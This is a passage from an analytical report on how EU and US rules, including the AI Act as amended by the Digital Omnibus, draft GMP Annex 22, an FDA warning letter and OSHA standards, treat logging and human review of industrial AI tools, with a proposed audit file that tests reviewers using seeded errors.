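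Learning from product quality is better than learning from operators' approvals, because whether a tablet or capsule is bad doesn't depend on how much the operator trusts the model. But operators see results only for the settings they try. If the model recommends 40 units of pressure and everyone starts there, the plant may never discover that 55 would have worked better. Occasional planned trials of other settings, within safe limits, would provide the missing data.

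Schneider Electric, which makes electrical and automation equipment, gives new technicians glasses that display manuals, diagnostics and AI-generated solutions while they work. The company reports that the time to mastery has halved, from 18 to nine (presumably months). Operators verify and improve the AI's suggestions, a process the playbook calls a "calibrated trust loop".

"Calibrated" implies that technicians' trust in the suggestions roughly matches how reliable the suggestions are. To show that, Schneider would have to measure how often technicians reject wrong suggestions and how often they reject right ones, and the column reports neither figure. Faster training doesn't show it, because a technician who follows every suggestion may look competent in half the time as long as the suggestions are right, and new technicians are the least able to tell when one is wrong. Schneider could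 test this by adding a few wrong suggestions to training exercises, where nobody works on live equipment.

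## What law and regulators require of logging, monitoring and human review

Current EU and US law does not appear to require Schneider to run such a test. Most binding rules on industrial AI cover tools whose failure could injure someone directly, and many engineering assistants fall outside them. Rules that require human review usually specify who the reviewer must be and what she must be able to do, but not what share of errors she must catch.

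### Which tools the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An industrial tool can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 6(1) covers safety components of products under certain EU product-safety laws, if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Of the products under these laws, lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres are the most relevant to industry.

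The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component with effect from 27 July 2026. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Tools used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or user assistance are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

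The tools below would probably fall as follows. This is a reading of the text, since no court has ruled on these cases.

| Tool | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Assistant that drafts maintenance instructions in a factory | Not high-risk, because it is not part of a regulated product and has no listed use |
| Camera that looks for scratches on covers | Not high-risk, because it does quality control with no safety aspect |
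| Tool that proposes machining corrections | Not high-risk, because it optimises performance |
| Controller that keeps a gas network within safe pressure | High-risk under Annex III |
| System that shuts down a pressure vessel before it overheats | High-risk if the vessel needs an outside assessment |
| System that stops a press when a hand enters it | Mainly under the Machinery Regulation |
| AI software that scores reviewers on their work | High-risk under Annex III, which covers monitoring of employees |

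The camera that checks brake components for cracks is harder to classify. It may be the most dangerous of the plant's inspection tools, because a missed crack could kill a driver. But it probably falls outside the high-risk class, because it stands beside the production line and is not a component of the brake.

A plant can also make a tool high-risk by changing the tool's purpose. If shift leaders routinely used a drafting assistant to decide whether a line may run with a guard bypassed, the plant might become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a manufacturer. The original supplier would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but the amended Article 25 exempts it if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

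Article 4 requires every plant that uses AI at work to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use AI with an understanding of its limits. Since the Omnibus, it expressly doesn't require a company to guarantee any particular level of literacy, so a training course can satisfy it even if nobody tests whether participants notice more errors afterwards.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

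The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A plant that builds its own tool is both. The Omnibus left Articles 12, 14, 26 and 73 unchanged and changed only the part of Article 72 on guidance. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

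Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article sets minimum log entries only for remote biometric identification, so an industrial system might comply without recording which revision of a manual it used.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). That minimum would have been about five weeks too short for record 0417.

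Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and detect anomalies;
- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- disregard or reverse an output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

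Neither article sets a catch rate for human reviewers or expressly requires anyone to measure one. An authority could argue that a provider can't show "effective" oversight without testing it, but a deployer could probably comply by appointing a trained engineer with the power to reject outputs, even if that engineer misses half of the errors. Article 15, by contrast, requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but not the reviewers' catch rate.

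Article 72 requires each provider to have a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. The European Union dropped its intention to make a template for the plan compulsory, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one. A provider could include reviewers' catch rates in its plan, but Article 72 requires evidence that the system still complies, not that reviewers perform well.

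Article 73 covers serious incidents: deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The provider must report an incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers must inform the provider immediately.

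Errors that reviewers catch don't count as serious incidents, and neither do most of the errors they miss. A leaking flange that injured nobody would probably not count, even if a high-risk system had supplied the torque value. Authorities therefore can't use the incident reports to estimate how many errors reviewers miss.

### When the duties start

The Omnibus postponed the main duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

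| Date | What starts or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support AI literacy (amended in July 2026) |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, such as the gas-network controller |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for safety components of products such as lifts and pressure equipment; latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

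The delay covers the rules for classifying systems as well as Articles 12, 14 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But until the classification rules apply, it is hard to tell which industrial systems count as high-risk, so Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Some systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a gas-network controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after December without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Suppliers that frequently update their software are more likely to lose this exemption, depending on which updates count as significant. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not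 change.

The duties may also be reduced for lifts, pressure equipment and similar products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act.

### AI in machinery

The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply. EUROGIP, a French workplace-risk organisation, describes the change as a move to sector-specific rules. An AI system that stops a press when a hand enters can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but Articles 12, 14, 26, 72 and 73 don't apply to it directly.

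Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, reflecting the AI Act's rules on matters such as logging, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

The list of rules that the Commission must carry over does not include Article 26. The maker of the press will have to design it for human oversight, but the plant that runs it may have no matching duty under AI law to appoint competent overseers or keep the logs. The new requirements will go into an annex on machine design and construction, which is unlikely to include duties for users. European workplace-safety law still requires the plant to provide safe equipment and train its workers.

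The Machinery Regulation has its own AI rules, which start on 20 January 2027. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It isn't clear whether this includes a model that the maker trains once and then freezes. Machines with such behaviour must also be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year. None of these requirements involves measuring how well an operator notices the machine's mistakes.

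### Annex 22 and the manufacture of medicines

Medicines makers have to follow a set of quality rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP). The EU's GMP guide has no annex on AI in force yet. On 7 July 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on a new Annex 22, which inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had developed with an international association of inspectorates, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*.

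Annex 22 was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. Scilife, which sells software to drug manufacturers, reports that the EMA's inspectors planned to deliver a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of the year, though this was not a target for adoption. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), a newsletter of 17 November, still called it a draft in its headline. In the meantime, AI tools come under the general rules on computerised systems in Annex 11, which European Pharmaceutical Review notes were last substantively updated in 2011.

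The draft allows only static models with deterministic output for critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model doesn't learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. The draft would therefore allow a camera system to reject cracked tablets if its model met both conditions.

The draft excludes generative AI and language models from critical uses. An assistant could not write the production instructions for a batch, but it might help with a non-critical document if a qualified person took responsibility for the result. The final version may not keep this ban. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA was reassessing the ban and had arranged a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Another article by GMP Publishing reports that many respondents to the consultation wanted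 rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a technology.

The draft is unusually specific about human reviewers. A company may test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, but it then has to define that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor her training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. If the use is critical enough, she may have to check every output. The draft also expects a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company has to know how well its human inspectors perform before it replaces them.

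Of these rules, this comes closest to requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors, which a test with seeded errors would provide. The draft sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so one who misses 30 per cent every month would still count as performing consistently.

### A warning letter about unreviewed documents

The US medicines regulator, the FDA, already treats a missing review as a violation. Its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, followed an October 2025 inspection of a small homeopathic drug maker in Michigan. The company told investigators that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. These documents determine what goes into a drug and how workers make it.

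The FDA found that the company had failed to review the documents for accuracy and compliance. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The rule is much older than generative AI and applies no matter who or what wrote the document.

The investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its process, which means showing that the process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she hadn't known of this requirement because the AI agent never told her about it. Like a missing step in a procedure, the omission would have been hard to spot, even with careful reading, for someone who didn't know the rules.

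AI was only one of the company's problems. The investigators saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. The letter would probably have gone out even if the company hadn't used AI. It doesn't identify a particular mistake in the AI-written documents, so it isn't evidence of their quality. The company had stopped production by the time of the letter.

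If production resumes, an authorised member of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" used for GMP work. The FDA says the review is meant to ensure that the documents are accurate and compliant, but it does not require proof that the reviewer can find errors.

National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, acting head of the FDA's drug centre, as requiring an expert reviewer. The article raises two questions that the FDA had not settled: how much review is enough, and whether a company may review less as it gathers evidence that a tool is reliable. Without answers, quality staff have good reason to sign everything, and a plant could respond by giving them more documents than they can read.

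According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The case matters for the assistant that drafts maintenance instructions only if the assistant is used in a drug plant. The law requires drug plants to have written procedures for cleaning and maintaining production equipment, so the quality unit would have to approve many of the assistant's drafts.

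### Workplace safety in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace-safety law in the United States. It has no regulations specifically for AI in safety programmes, but its general rules still apply, as an article in the National Law Review explains. The law requires each employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An employer can buy a tool to help with this duty, but can't transfer the duty to the tool or its supplier.

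Suppose a camera meant to warn workers who come too close to a press fails to detect one. The employer, not the worker, chose the camera and its position and could have installed a physical guard. OSHA's machine guarding standard requires guards whether or not there is a camera, so the camera can only supplement them.

Other standards require people to take particular actions. An employer must have written procedures for cutting the power before maintenance and must train workers to use them. At least once a year, an authorised employee who doesn't use the procedure must inspect how it works in practice and correct any faults. A procedure drafted by the plant's AI assistant is legally the employer's own, so a missing step is the employer's violation.

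The annual inspection checks real work, so it is a stronger safeguard than a signature on a draft. It may reveal that crews skip a step or that the procedure omits a valve. But it doesn't measure what share of faulty drafts the reviewer stops, and a dangerous procedure could remain in use for as long as a year before the next inspection.

The article also advises employers to decide who must respond to each alert and how quickly, to retest tools after changes to the equipment or layout, and to keep records of alerts and corrections. Neither this advice nor the joint guidance on AI in operational technology is legally binding.

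### China's work on industrial agents

China has begun to discuss reliability tests for industrial AI agents, but there is little sign yet of a binding rule. *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, describes a conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December with a forum on how such agents work together and how to test their reliability. The Internet Society of China was one of the hosts. Testing the agents would not show how well people catch their errors.

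### The file an auditor would need

A plant whose tools fall outside all these rules still benefits from keeping one file per tool, because a customer, insurer or accident investigator may want to see it. PharmTech (2026) draws a useful list from the Purolea case: controlled source material, qualified review, approval by the quality unit, version history and proof that someone checked the final record before use. For the maintenance assistant, a complete file would contain the following.

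| Part | Contents | Where the law requires something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Approved and forbidden uses; why the plant considers the tool not high-risk; who decided this and when | AI Act, in the provider's documentation of high-risk systems |
| Versions and sources | Model, prompt and document index; revision of each manual; approval of each change | GMP rules |
| Logs | A full record of each draft, as in record 0417 | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
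| Reviewers | Training, the equipment each one knows, and written authority to reject a draft | AI Act, for high-risk systems; GMP rules |
| Decisions | The original draft, the values the reviewer looked up, her decision and its time | GMP rules |
| Tests of the gate | Test plan, pass mark, number and type of seeded errors, and how many passed every check | Draft Annex 22, in part |
| Monitoring | Control charts, reference set results and what the plant did about each alarm | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
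| Incidents | Escaped errors, other affected drafts, corrections and reports to authorities | AI Act, for serious incidents; OSHA, for serious injuries |
| Fallback | Who may suspend the tool, and when staff last practised working without it | AI Act, in part |

Record 0417 would satisfy an auditor checking only whether a review took place, even though its torque value was out of date. The auditor could learn from the tests of the gate how often reviewers miss such errors.

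Those tests are also the part a plant has most reason to leave out. If a plant measures a catch rate of 70 per cent, it has written evidence that its reviewers miss three in ten faulty drafts, and an injured technician's lawyer could use that evidence. Without the test, the plant's records would show only that reviewers signed the drafts. Regulators could reduce this incentive by asking for the test results and treating a missing test as worse than a poor result.

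The auditor should choose the sample herself. If one record in ten doesn't give the revision of its source, a random sample of 20 has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. She should start from finished work orders instead of the AI log, because the log contains only drafts that went through the approved assistant. A work order without a matching record may lead her to a procedure that someone wrote with a personal AI account.
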